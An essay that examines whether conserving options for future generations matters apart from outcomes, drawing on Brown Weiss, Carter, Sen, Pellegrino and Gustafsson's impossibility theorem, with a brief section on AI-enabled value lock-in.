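# Does preserving options matter apart from the outcomes it enables?

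## The principle of conserving options and the objection to it

Under the principle of conserving options, people living now may use what they inherited but must not unduly narrow the choices open to later generations. Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer at Georgetown University, developed this principle of fairness between generations in the 1980s for natural resources and cultural heritage, most fully in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*. Writers on technology have since applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence, where they fear an arrangement that nobody can undo.

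*Our Posterity* (2026), an essay for the 250th anniversary of the American Declaration of Independence, traces the principle, though not its name, to letters between Thomas Jefferson and James Madison in 1789 and 1790. Jefferson thought that the living hold the earth in trust and should not bind the next generation with their debts, laws or constitutions, which he wanted to expire every nineteen years. Madison replied that generations overlap, and that the improvements one of them makes become part of what the next inherits. Both had a point, because building something lasting closes options, but lasting things are also much of what successors have reason to be grateful for.

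The objection to the principle is that options matter only for what they lead to. On this view, losing an option does not harm successors who fare just as well without it. The principle's defenders have made more than one claim, and the strength of the objection depends on which claim they are making.

### Brown Weiss's three principles

In a chapter published by the United Nations University, Brown Weiss proposes three principles. Conservation of options requires each generation to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that it does not unduly restrict later generations' options for solving their problems and satisfying their own values. Under conservation of quality, people must leave the planet in at least as good a state as they found it. Conservation of access requires each generation to give its members equitable rights to use what earlier generations left, and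 to preserve those rights for later generations.

Diversity and quality can change independently, as she illustrates with a trust fund that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps these for shares in worse energy and computer companies, the fund's quality falls but its diversity stays the same. Putting everything into one oil company may preserve the fund's value but ruin its diversity. A generation can therefore violate conservation of options while leaving its successors assets worth just as much.

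Her justification begins with a thought experiment adapted from John Rawls. She argues that a generation that did not know where in time it stood would want to inherit the Earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation did, with equally good access to it. In *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss adds four tests for any resulting principle. It should let the living use resources without greatly burdening later generations or making great sacrifices themselves. It should also be reasonably clear in application, fit the values of different cultures, and not require anyone to predict what later generations will value. The case for conserving options rests mainly on this last test. Since nobody can foresee the values of later generations, Brown Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, concludes that the living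 have to leave them the means to satisfy whatever values they turn out to have.

She also makes a more practical argument, that variety helps people cope. When something disturbs an ecosystem with many species and strains, some of them survive and multiply, whereas a farmer with a single crop has to work hard to keep weeds and pests from wiping it out. Trustees and investors spread their holdings for the same reason. She concedes that some theoretical work suggests ecosystems grow more fragile as they grow more complex, so she asks for the kinds of diversity that make a system robust rather than as much diversity as possible.

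Her example of a resource that people used up too early is helium. She notes that people burned off the natural gas from helium-bearing deposits before they recognised that helium was valuable. A generation that had asked only what its successors would want from those deposits would have got the answer wrong, so the example supports her ban on prediction. (Economists use the term quasi-option value for the expected gain from delaying an irreversible act when waiting may bring information.) But the harm she names, higher real prices for later generations, is an outcome, so a critic who cares only about outcomes can accept the whole example.

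One objection is that the surest way to conserve options is to change nothing, which would leave poor people poor. Brown Weiss thinks this objection misapplies the principle. Every investment closes off some options. Land under solar panels, for example, cannot grow crops while the panels stand. But the panels may save scarce gas, and new technology can supply substitutes for what people use up, a point Brown Weiss (1993) repeats in *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources*. She asks people to maintain diversity on balance, and reserves extreme caution for cases such as a dam or a mine that would destroy something unique. The principle therefore depends heavily on the words "unduly" and "on balance", which permit many losses. She acknowledges that the indices for weighing gains against losses do not yet exist.

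### Options, foreclosure and lock-in

An *option* is something a person or a generation can do or bring about, whether or not they do it. Someone with a bicycle and a free Sunday has the option of riding to the coast, even if she stays in bed. An *option set* contains all the options a chooser has in a given situation, exactly one of which will come about. A diner who can order one of five dishes or leave has a set of six options.

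*Foreclosure* is an act that removes an option for good, or makes it too costly to recover. Throwing away the only copy of a family photograph is foreclosure. So is selling the family house, if prices then rise too far for the family ever to buy it back. Putting up solar panels is not foreclosure if the farmer can take them down again. Brown Weiss uses a similar test for acts that infringe the rights of later generations, asking among other things whether the effects are irreversible, or reversible only at unacceptable cost.

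*Lock-in* is a state in which an arrangement has become very hard to change, whatever people later want. For example, typists learn the standard keyboard layout because keyboards have it, and manufacturers build it because typists know it, so anyone with a better layout has to win over both groups at once. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, treats lock-in as the strict form of path dependence, the influence of past decisions on later ones. Ordinary path dependence may only make an alternative harder to adopt, while lock-in puts it out of reach. Lock-in requires neither malice nor a superior product. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate over AI and existential risk, lists coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and small accidents among the usual causes. Lock-in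 can therefore develop gradually, without any single act of closing off options that someone might have forbidden.

The remaining two terms are *instrumental value* and *intrinsic value*. Something has instrumental value because of what it leads to. A bus ticket, for example, is valuable because it gets you a ride, and it becomes worthless if the bus is cancelled. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, as many people would say of an afternoon with an old friend, even if nothing came of it. The dispute is over whether all options have only instrumental value.

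### Three claims in one slogan

People who say "we should keep options open" may be making any of three claims. The instrumental claim is that options lead to good outcomes, because people with more ways of responding to problems tend to respond better. The intrinsic claim is that options are good in themselves, so a century with fewer of them is worse in that respect, even if events turn out exactly the same. Some philosophers use the term "non-specific value" for the value of having options as such, beyond the value of the particular things one can do. The entitlement claim is that the living owe their successors options whatever those successors do with them, just as a borrower owes a lender repayment even if the lender plans to gamble the money away.

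Suppose that a gene bank holds the last seeds of a wild wheat, that no farmer will ever need them, and that the present generation lets them rot. On the instrumental claim, later generations lost nothing, although the neglect was still reckless because nobody could know how it would turn out. On the intrinsic claim, they lost something, perhaps very little. On the entitlement claim, the present generation may have wronged them even if no one was ever worse off. If the bank held a lethal virus instead, someone who holds only the instrumental claim would want it destroyed if it was more likely to kill than to help. Someone who holds the intrinsic claim would probably agree, but would have to count the lost option as a small loss. Someone who holds the entitlement claim would have to decide whether later generations have any right to options of that kind.

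In practice, arguments for preserving options combine claims about outcomes with claims about entitlements. In the United Nations Development Programme's *Hope for an equitable future*, readers imagine being born at an unknown time and wanting all options open "for future generations to flourish". The text then moves from this outcome to an entitlement, describing a legacy of choice as the only way to ensure fair shares. *Our Posterity* combines the two more carefully. It describes what the living owe as the means for successors to make their own world, which is an entitlement. But it measures those means by inclusive wealth, the value of everything a society can use for production, from soils to knowledge, and it values each asset by what it can add to wellbeing. It allows that some irreplaceable assets are worth more than anything people could build in their place. Still, an option that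 could add nothing to anyone's wellbeing would have no value by this measure.

Brown Weiss herself holds the instrumental claim and the claim about rights, and the intrinsic claim plays little part in her argument. Her practical case is that diversity promotes survival and robustness and spreads risk. She also insists that later generations have rights, because if the living had only obligations, they would be tempted to define them in their own favour or treat them as noblesse oblige. She answers the objection that people cannot hold rights before they can be identified by arguing that a generation holds its rights as a group, whoever its members turn out to be. In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), she grants that one could also speak of obligations alone.

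That matters for the objection, because whoever says that options matter only for what they lead to is denying the intrinsic claim but accepting the instrumental one. Their view also doesn't rule out the entitlement, since people can be owed things that have only instrumental value, such as money. To reject the entitlement, a critic needs a further premise, for instance that the living owe their successors good lives and nothing else. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, will accept something like that, but it is a separate premise and needs its own defence.

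### How the principle reached AI

The principle spread partly through law. In her 1997 reply, Brown Weiss reports that a group of experts for the United Nations had named options, quality and access as components of fairness between generations. She also cites a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines let forty-two children sue over rainforest leases on behalf of themselves and generations to come. According to *Intergenerational Equity* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, many international and domestic tribunals recognise the general principle of fairness between generations. This recognition shows that lawyers accept duties to later generations, but it does not settle whether a lost option is a loss in itself.

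Such duties could extend beyond the environment. *For You Will Still Be Here Tomorrow*, a study of the legal doctrine, anticipates that awareness of dispersed long-term risks may lead courts to apply it more widely. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Brown Weiss lists artificial intelligence, nuclear war, cyber war and pandemics among the threats that make her framework more urgent.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse (2025) give a much fuller account of what AI might close off. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive faster than human institutions can deliberate. The dangers they discuss include value lock-in mechanisms, which are technologies a group could use to entrench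 its views and values for an extremely long time.

Loyalty is the clearest case. Today even a dictator depends on supporters who may desert him. If AI systems ran the army and the bureaucracy, he would need far fewer of them, and the regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy a text unchanged. AI surveillance and lie detection would also make dissenters easier to find.

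Other mechanisms don't require a dictator. Two countries might sign a treaty that their automated militaries enforce indefinitely, even after both governments regret it. Believers might use brain-computer interfaces or advances in neuroscience to make their own and their children's convictions almost impossible to change. A world government would have no rival states, and if AI helped it entrench itself, its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

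These arguments are mostly projections of what technology could do, though MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments already use AI for video surveillance. Both also see benefits in some of the same tools. Surveillance could help catch a bioterrorist, and binding commitments could allow agreements that both sides want but cannot now trust each other to keep.

They also measure importance by the value of outcomes. They call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best result. They say explicitly that this depends on what is probable, not on what is possible. Under a stable global tyranny, for example, a revolution might remain possible but very unlikely, so humanity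 would keep its potential but lose most of its expected value. By this measure, an option that nobody will ever manage to take is worth almost nothing. One can therefore fear lock-in as much as they do without believing that options have value of their own.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) comes closer to the intrinsic and entitlement claims, on the scale of a single life. It argues that an AI system can be accurate, fair, explainable and under supervision, and still weaken people's capacity to make the choices that shape their lives. It proposes testing whether the system preserves the openness and revisability through which a future becomes a person's own. A critic could answer that a weakened capacity to choose is itself a bad outcome, and the disagreement would then be partly about what counts as an outcome.

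### Lines of criticism

Some philosophers hold that an option's value lies entirely in what one could do with it, so merely having it adds nothing. An impossibility theorem shows that the intrinsic value of choice conflicts with other conditions that look just as reasonable. If successors face infinitely many options, it is unclear what leaving them more or fewer would mean. Extra options can make people worse off by making them less satisfied with what they choose or less willing to choose at all. In bargaining and conflict, a party can gain by destroying some of its own options. Some technologies may be so dangerous that successors would do better without the option of using them. People who have adjusted their wants to fewer options may never miss what they lost, which makes it hard to say whom the loss harmed.

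## Philosophical arguments over whether options matter in themselves

Philosophers have mostly debated the value of options for individuals. Suppose Nora is leaving school and wants to be a baker. In one case, ten trades in her town take apprentices, and she picks the bakery. In the other, an official has closed every apprenticeship except the bakery's. Either way, she bakes for forty years, earns the same and enjoys the work just as much. Someone who thinks options matter only for what they lead to will conclude that losing the other nine options did not make her worse off.

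### Carter on non-specific value

The political philosopher Ian Carter makes the fullest case against that conclusion in *A measure of freedom* (1999). He starts from the fact that liberals often call for more freedom, equal freedom or the greatest possible freedom. These calls make sense only if people can have more or less freedom overall, and if it matters how much they have. Carter therefore argues that freedom has *non-specific value*, which is independent of the value of being free to do particular things. Liberals want people to be free to vote, marry and worship, but they also want them to have a good measure of freedom in general.

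In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter tells Costella (2021) that freedom has value both as such (its non-specific value) and because of the other things it brings about or forms part of. Nora's chance to become a baker is valuable because she loves baking. On Carter's view, her ten options also have some value simply because they give her a certain amount of freedom, even if she never thinks about the other nine.

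The political philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka doubt that the concept of overall freedom adds anything. If people are freer the more valuable their options are, then measuring their freedom adds nothing to a list of those options' values. Carter told Costella that they are right about this way of measuring freedom, but that they overlook measuring it without asking how good the options are. His own measure uses the physical extent of the actions open to a person.

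Non-specific value need not be intrinsic. Carter compares freedom with money, which people want without a particular purchase in mind, because it will buy whatever they turn out to want. Money is only a means, but its value doesn't depend on any one thing it can buy. Non-specific value also need not be unconditional, meaning good whatever the circumstances and whatever comes with it. Carter claims only that more freedom is good as far as it goes, so an extra option can benefit a person in some way and still leave them worse off overall.

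His instrumental argument for non-specific value rests on ignorance. At sixteen, Nora does not know what she will want at forty, so she cannot pick out the useful options in advance. Her best chance of having the one she needs later is to have many. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly that because nobody knows which experiments will lead to progress, societies benefit from letting many people try many things.

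Brown Weiss reasons the same way when she refuses to predict what later generations will value. A critic who cares only about outcomes can accept all of this reasoning. The nine other trades have value because one of them might lead to something good, even though nobody can say which. That value shrinks as people learn more. If Nora knew at sixteen that she would bake happily for the rest of her working life, the other nine apprenticeships would be of no use to her.

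Ignorance about the future is also rarely complete. People today do not know what people will want in two hundred years, but they can be fairly sure that clean water will matter more than another brand of toothpaste. The argument therefore supports preserving a wide variety of options but giving more weight to those likely to be useful.

### Fasting and starving

Options can also be part of something valuable instead of a means to it. A gift, for example, is a gift only if the giver could have kept it. Carter and others make a similar claim about autonomy, which means running one's life by one's own judgement. On their view, someone who could never have done otherwise has not run her own life, however well it went. Non-specific value is then *constitutive*, because having options is part of being autonomous.

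The economist Amartya Sen gives the best-known example. One person fasts and another starves because there is no food, and both may be equally undernourished. But fasting means going without food when one could eat, so taking away the food makes fasting impossible. Whether the first person is fasting therefore depends on an option he did not take. In the same way, Nora chose her career if she picked the bakery while other careers were open to her, but not if the official had closed everything else.

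Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows that two people can be in the same physical condition and still be living differently. But someone who goes without food is fasting rather than starving if even one decent meal is within reach, and a second meal would not make it any more of a fast. The alternative also has to be reasonable, since someone whose only other option is poisoned bread is not fasting. The contrast therefore supports the value of having some reasonable alternative, but it doesn't show that each further option adds more value, as Carter needs it to.

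Defenders of non-specific value can reply with Thomas Hurka's argument that turning an option down is itself a way of affecting the world, which would make every further option count for something. Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher who shares Carter's view that freedom has value whatever it is a freedom to do, accepts a version of this argument. If one official had closed only the tannery, Nora's decision not to be a tanner would no longer have made any difference, but few people would think that she had lost much. Gustafsson (2020) raises a formal difficulty in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, arguing that five plausible conditions on the intrinsic value of choice cannot all hold.

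A critic can also accommodate Sen's example by treating "fasting" and "starving" as different outcomes, so that options still matter only for the outcomes they make possible. But if outcomes include which other options were open, the two versions of Nora's life no longer have the same outcome, and the critic can no longer say that she lost nothing.

### When an extra option makes things worse

Economists usually assume that an extra option cannot hurt. According to *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of Pomona College course notes, the reasoning is that anyone who doesn't want the new option can ignore it, and anyone who does want it gains. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin disagrees in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), arguing that a new option can change a person's situation even if she never takes it. She may have to spend time and effort comparing it with the others, and she becomes responsible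 for results that used to be a matter of luck.

One of his cases concerns prenatal testing. Before such tests existed, parents did not choose whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. Once the tests exist and the law permits abortion, having such a child becomes more a matter of choice, according to notes from Pomona College. Parents who would never have ended the pregnancy can still have the child, but they now have to make a decision, and relatives may ask them why they didn't end the pregnancy.

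Nora might have similar trouble in the town with ten trades. Her parents could press her to train as an accountant, and she might spend a miserable summer deciding. If she would then bake happily for forty years anyway, the official who closed the other nine apprenticeships would leave her slightly better off by sparing her that summer.

Dworkin's cases refute the claim that more choice is always better overall, but not Carter's weaker claim that options have some value as such, which other things can outweigh. The prenatal case is an awkward example of simply adding an option, because the test also removes the chance to have the child without anyone having decided. Someone who wants to conserve options could count that as a loss. People applying the conservation principle therefore cannot assess a new option on its own, because it may change all the others.

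Kymlicka, who doubted that overall freedom was worth discussing, also argues that people value a marriage, a craft or a faith for its own sake, but value the freedom to choose because it helps them find such commitments and abandon those that turn out to be mistaken. If choosing were valuable in itself, someone who reconsidered his whole life every morning would live better than someone who stuck with a vocation, which seems absurd. Nora cares about bread, and she would not think her career had gone well partly because she could have been a plumber.

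The point about reconsidering every morning shows that constant choosing is not what makes a life good. Carter can agree, since his claim is about having options, and a baker who never thinks of leaving still has them. Kymlicka's account of what people care about is harder to answer. Still, many people would think something was wrong with their marriage if their parents had forced them into it, even with the person they would have picked. Anyone who holds that only the projects count has to explain that reaction.

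### Options that add no value but still make a difference

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, imagines two communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow under a dictatorship, agrees completely with the Party and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, spends her free time campaigning for communism and is just as happy. He thinks most people will judge that Rose has the better life, although both achieve the same valued end.

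A defender of non-specific value can then argue that if Rose's life is better, something else about it must differ from Vasilij's. The ends are equally good, so the difference must be her greater freedom. And if freedom makes her life better, it must add some value of its own. Pellegrino accepts every step except the last. He argues that a feature can affect the value of a whole without having any value itself.

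He compares freedom to the silly jokes that friends tell each other. The jokes are not good in themselves, since they may fall flat or give offence when told to a stranger, but they bring out the camaraderie and trust that make a friendship good. He thinks freedom does the same for whatever else is good in a life. He insists that this doesn't make freedom a mere means, since the jokes do not cause the friendship.

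Pellegrino compares three more lives to show that freedom doesn't simply add value. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano when he was barely old enough to know what it was. He became a gifted pianist and has never been able to imagine another life. Franz, a peasant's son, came late to the violin, chose it out of love and won acclaim, though he has less talent than Ludwig. Wolfgang drifted freely from one bizarre venture to another, achieved nothing and now lives on welfare. Pellegrino ranks Franz first, Ludwig second and Wolfgang last. He also thinks Wolfgang's freedom makes his life worse, because the waste was his own doing.

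Some people will dispute these judgements because they feel that Wolfgang's life was at least his own. Pellegrino's objection about quantity is more troublesome for Carter. Suppose that a good vocation is worth 100 and that every option, good or pointless, adds 1 simply by being an option. Someone whose only option is the vocation then has 101, so someone whose only options are 102 ways of stacking pebbles is better off, with 102. However good the vocation is, some number of pointless options will outweigh it. Pellegrino calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion".

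A defender can avoid this by capping non-specific value. If it can never total more than 50, no number of pebble-stackings will match the value of the vocation. But the cap is a problem for anyone who wants to conserve options, because a society that already has a great many would be close to the cap and would lose almost no non-specific value if it lost one.

Pellegrino also argues that non-specific value excludes the value of the options themselves, so a pair of pointless options would be just as good as a pair that includes a good one. This objection is unfair to Carter, who counts both kinds of value.

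Pellegrino's own view also shifts. Sometimes he treats freedom as a condition without which good things lose their value, and sometimes as something that only increases the value they already have. On the first view, Ludwig's music would be worth nothing because he never chose it, and he could not rank above Wolfgang. Pellegrino needs the second view to rank him higher. Near the end of his paper, however, he ranks someone with one good option equal to someone with only pointless options, although he had earlier ranked the single good option higher.

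On the milder version, Nora has a better life if she chose the bakery than if the official left her with nothing else. The other nine trades add no value of their own, and if she had hated all ten, having ten would have been no better than having one. This matters for the conservation principle because someone can deny that options have any value in themselves and still hold that Nora lost something when the official closed them, even though her working life went exactly the same. A critic who says she lost nothing has to reject both Pellegrino's view and Carter's.

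### Options owed out of respect

Carter and Pellegrino both ask what options contribute to the value of a life or a state of affairs. A tradition that owes much to Immanuel Kant asks instead how people should treat one another. Moral philosophers call this the difference between the good and the right. If options are good, people have a reason to produce more of them, but if people owe each other options out of respect, they have a reason to leave other people's options alone, whether or not those options make anyone's life better. Closing Nora's bakery to make room for three workshops would raise the town's total, but an official who respected her would still have a reason not to do it.

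Kramer argues that a state can disrespect adults of sound mind by banning a drug to keep them from harming themselves, because the ban treats them as unable to judge what is good for them. The freedom to do something foolish can therefore deserve respect even though doing it would be worthless.

Distrust explains only some objections to removing options. Suppose an artist fences off a marsh for an open-air installation, and a man who might have walked there no longer can. She had no opinion about his judgement, so she did not insult it. A broader objection is that people are agents, who affect events through what they do and what they decline to do, and the fence removes one way he could have done so. That gives the artist some reason to leave the marsh open, though her plans for it may easily outweigh that reason.

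The philosopher Ralf Bader doubts that we have a reason to preserve every option for its own sake, since nobody has any reason to protect another person's freedom to torture or murder. He would count as freedoms only the things people may rightly do. One reply is that the police must stop anyone who means to kill, but people who would never kill still lose something when others make it impossible for them, because their restraint no longer makes any difference and others have failed to show trust in them. This may have some force where everyone is decent, but in any real society nobody can be sure who is decent, so the reason would count for very little against removing the option to murder.

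In terms of respect, the official clearly wronged Nora by closing the other nine trades, even though she would have picked the bakery anyway. If a flood had wrecked the other nine workshops instead, she would have had just as few options, but nobody would have wronged her. The objection that options matter only for what they lead to does not affect this judgment, because the wrong does not depend on a bad result. Reading someone's diary is likewise wrong even if the reader learns nothing and nobody ever finds out.

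Whether respect avoids the objection depends on where the duty comes from. Someone who says we should leave other people's options alone because it is good that agents have them is assuming the very value the critic denies, and the critic can ask again what is good about options that lead to nothing. A follower of Kant will answer that the duty comes directly from what persons are. Someone who judges acts only by their results will reject that answer, but then the disagreement is about whether any duties are independent of results, rather than about options in particular.

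Respect also protects less than a conservationist wants, because it forbids only interference and so gives no reason to rescue options that nature takes away. Hillel Steiner, whose theory of justice deals only with the restrictions people place on one another, counts a man as free to swim across a lake if nobody would stop him, even if he would drown halfway. But the man does not have the option of swimming across, because he can't do it. Likewise, staff who let the last seeds of a wild wheat rot have not obviously interfered with anyone, though they have left later farmers with fewer options.

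### When the chooser is a generation

A society may have options that none of its members has. A country can build a railway, abolish its monarchy or flood a valley for hydroelectric power, but no single citizen can. Individuals may also each have an option that they cannot all take. If one house stands empty on an island, any family on the mainland may be able to move there, but they cannot all do so. A generation's options are therefore not the sum of its members' options, and anyone who wants to conserve options has to say whose they mean.

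A country's options can even conflict with those of its people. An absolute ruler may be able to remake his country in many ways without his subjects having any say. If a constitution with courts and individual rights replaces him, the country as a whole may be able to do fewer things, while its people can do far more. Someone who tried to conserve only the country's options would have to count the constitution as a loss.

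Philosophers also disagree about whether a group's total freedom can change. Steiner holds that it cannot, because whatever freedom one member gains another loses. If he were right, the living could redistribute their successors' freedom but could not reduce it. Carter told Costella that the total can rise or fall, depending on property rights, scarcity and how far people cooperate and consume resources. He added that equality cannot be the only standard, since it would permit very little freedom for everyone. A long line of generations with equally few options would likewise satisfy a demand for equality, so the principle of conservation also needs to specify how much each generation should have.

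The argument from ignorance is stronger for a generation than for one person. A person's tastes may last forty years, but a society's are unlikely to last two hundred. People in a later generation can also try different things at once and learn from each other, so they can benefit from options that most of them never take.

Gerald Dworkin's objection to John Rawls limits this argument. In Rawls's thought experiment, people who do not know their own place in society choose principles for it, and they want the most extensive basic liberty that everyone can share. According to Pomona College, Dworkin objected that they cannot know whether the people they represent want the *most extensive* liberty, since most of us want laws that restrict some liberties, such as the liberty to pollute. Rawls answered that the choosers would ignore this fact. Brown Weiss adapts the thought experiment to generations,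 and Dworkin's objection applies there too. Not knowing what successors will value is a reason to leave them varied means, but it doesn't show that they would want every option the living could preserve. Brown Weiss can accept this because she asks for diversity that makes a system robust, not for as much diversity as possible.

The argument from autonomy is harder to apply to a society, because a society does not lead a life as a person does. Sen's contrast still holds to some extent. A country that votes every ten years to leave its coal in the ground is abstaining from coal, while a country with no coal is just doing without it. But a citizen who lost the vote is not abstaining. If members had no share in the decision, keeping the option open for the country did nothing for their autonomy. Pellegrino's view has the same problem. What successors achieve may be worth more if they could have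 done otherwise, but it is unclear why that would be true for people who never had a say.

Respect raises a different difficulty, since successors do not yet exist to be respected or trusted, but this does not defeat the argument. Someone who buries a landmine wrongs the child who steps on it twenty years later, even if the child was not yet born when it was buried. The living can also insult people they will never meet. Founders who write a clause that no majority may ever amend, because they expect their grandchildren to be foolish, treat those grandchildren much as Kramer's state treats its citizens. They have less excuse than the state, since they cannot know anything about their grandchildren's judgement.

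Respect for successors counts most clearly against binding them on purpose, and less clearly against using things up. The people who burned off the natural gas from helium-bearing deposits, and so let the helium escape, had no opinion about their successors' judgement, just as the artist had none about the judgement of the man who might have walked in her marsh. They wronged their successors as agents, if at all, only by leaving them one fewer way to act. The living do that with almost every road and reservoir they build, so this reason cannot count for much in any single case. The argument against exhausting a resource therefore has to rest mainly on what successors are likely to need it for, which is a matter of outcomes.

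## An impossibility theorem about the intrinsic value of choice

Carter and Pellegrino both argue from judgements about particular lives, and other people may not share those judgements. Gustafsson, a philosopher then at the universities of Gothenburg and York, argues more generally. He sets out conditions that any intrinsic value of choice would have to meet, proves that no ranking of option sets can meet them all, and concludes that choice has no intrinsic value.

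His main example is insurance. Someone who can either buy a policy or go without faces the option set {buy, skip}, while someone who has to buy one faces {buy}. If choice has intrinsic value, it should be better to face {buy, skip}, other things being equal, even for someone who would buy the policy either way. In assessing the freedom a set offers, Gustafsson counts only the choices people face at the time, not any further choices that taking an option would open up later.

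### The conditions

The theorem depends on the difference between what a rational person *may* prefer and what they *must* prefer. Insurance costs money and going without it leaves a risk, so a rational person may prefer either. But any rational person must prefer a free policy to paying for the same one. An option is *dominated* when every rational person would rank it below another option in the same set, so paying for a policy is dominated when the same policy is available for free.

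Gustafsson thinks that people who believe choice has intrinsic value should begin with what he calls the Value of Rational Diversity. On this principle, if rational people may disagree about which of two options is better, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one. This is why {buy, skip} should offer better freedom of choice than {buy}.

They should also accept that dominated options add nothing. In Sen's example, a buyer is offered a second car that is just like the first except for a defective gearbox. She could not do any better with the second car available. Gustafsson grants that she has more choice in some trivial sense, but denies that her choice has become more valuable. People who design measures of freedom often make the same assumption. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025), for instance, assumes that adding dominated ways of living to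 those already open to a person does not make them freer.

Adding an option should not make freedom of choice worse, since the chooser keeps every old option. Situations with only one option should offer equally good freedom of choice. Having to accept a free policy is better than having to pay for one, but neither situation involves any choice. Finally, "at least as good freedom of choice as" should be transitive, like "at least as tall as". If set A offers at least as good freedom of choice as set B, and B offers at least as good freedom of choice as set C, then A offers at least as good freedom of choice as C.

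These five conditions conflict only if there is a case of what Gustafsson calls dominated diversity, in which rational people may rank two options either way but must prefer a third option to both. One example is buying insurance, skipping it or getting it free. The economist Robert Sugden gives another, a dental operation that a patient can have with pain but no side effects, with side effects but no pain, or with neither. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether pain is worse than side effects, but they should all want the operation with neither.

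### The proof

The proof takes seven steps.

1. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {free}, because adding options does no harm.
2. {buy, skip, free} does not offer better freedom of choice than {free}, because the free policy dominates both of the other options.
3. So {buy, skip, free} and {free} offer equally good freedom of choice.
4. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {buy, skip}, again because adding options does no harm.
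5. {buy, skip} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}, because rational people may disagree about whether to buy.
6. So {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}, by transitivity.
7. {free} does not offer better freedom of choice than {buy}, because each set has only one option.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. Step 6 holds because {free} is as good as the set of three, which is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}. If {buy} were at least as good as {free}, it would also be at least as good as {buy, skip}, which step 5 rules out. The extra value {buy, skip} gets for offering a real choice therefore carries over to {free}, where a person has to accept a free policy and has no choice.

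### Why Gustafsson gives up rational diversity

Anyone who accepts all but one of the conditions can use the proof to reject the remaining one, so logic alone does not settle which is false. Gustafsson rejects the Value of Rational Diversity because it is the only condition that implies that some option sets are better than others. Without it, one can hold that no option set has any intrinsic value of choice, so that all are equal in this respect and every other condition holds.

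That makes his solution tidy, but someone who thinks choice is valuable in itself can also restore consistency by dropping a different condition. So the argument works only if each of the other conditions is hard for them to deny.

Sugden objects that one could attack democracy in the same way. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings meets all of several conditions that look reasonable, yet few people conclude that democracy has no intrinsic value. Gustafsson answers that democracy may indeed be valuable only for its results, and that one of Arrow's conditions is doubtful anyway. The second answer is better, but it applies equally to his own theorem, because doubt about any one of its conditions is also a reason to doubt the conclusion he draws from it.

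Even if Gustafsson is right about all of them, much of the case for conserving options survives. He accepts that having more choice tends to help people get better outcomes, and neither Carter's argument from ignorance nor his comparison with money requires choice to have intrinsic value. In concluding that choice is merely instrumental, Gustafsson does not address Pellegrino's suggestion that freedom can improve other goods without having value of its own, although ranking option sets by how much they improve a life in this way might run into the same conflict.

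The theorem also does not affect the claim that the official wronged Nora, because that claim is about a duty of respect. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), Nicolas Côté's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, distinguishes the value of freedom from the liberties that people should have for other reasons. Defending the intrinsic value of legal freedom instead does not avoid the theorem, however, because, as Gustafsson points out, the same argument applies to sets of legally permitted options.

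### Hurka on saying no

Hurka rejects the assumption that dominated options add nothing, because he holds that turning options down is a valuable way of affecting the world. Someone with ten options can turn down nine and be responsible for each refusal, even if one was obviously the best.

Gustafsson asks us to imagine an employer who lets an employee keep her salary or choose any lower one. Nobody pressures her to accept a cut, and she ignores the offer. On Hurka's view, she now has something valuable that she lacked before, because she can turn down many lower salaries. Gustafsson finds this implausible. Hurka could not dismiss these options as trivial, because a large pay cut would change the employee's life. If the objection is that the cuts are too much alike, the employer can offer a few that differ widely.

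He also has a more general argument. Suppose an insurer offers three free policies that differ only in ways nobody could rationally care about. Having all three gives no more value of choice than having one. The insurer then starts charging for one policy (buy) and replaces another with no cover at all (skip), leaving the third unchanged (free). Making options worse cannot make the choice among them more valuable, so {buy, skip, free} has no more value of choice than {free}.

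Côté answers that even choosing among three nearly identical policies makes the customer responsible for a tiny difference in how her life goes. After the change, her life could go very differently depending on what she does, so she is responsible for much more. People make irrational choices, and they are responsible for those as well as for sensible ones. Someone might even take pride in avoiding irrational choices.

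Côté presents Gustafsson as assuming that every gain in freedom would have intrinsic value, but the theorem assumes only that a choice has some intrinsic value when rational people may rank its options either way. Côté's reply still threatens the proof because step 2 fails if dominated options count. He also proposes a ranking that shows this reply is consistent. He scores each option from zero to one by how widely the person who took it would be responsible for the result, adds up the scores, and multiplies the total by one less than the set's diversity. A single option has a diversity of one, so having to buy insurance and having to accept it free both score zero. Having all three options scores higher than either.

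A drawback of this view is that it implies the employee gains something from being able to cut her own pay. Côté's emphasis on responsibility makes this easier to accept when someone could really make the mistake, like a customer who might never get round to claiming a free policy. It is much harder to believe of an employee who would never consider a pay cut. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, develops a narrower version of Hurka's idea. People express what they care about by choosing one thing over others, such as a present for a partner, and they can do so only if they have something to turn down. She assumes that an extra option adds to this value only if it differs meaningfully from the existing ones, so a long list of similar pay cuts would add almost nothing.

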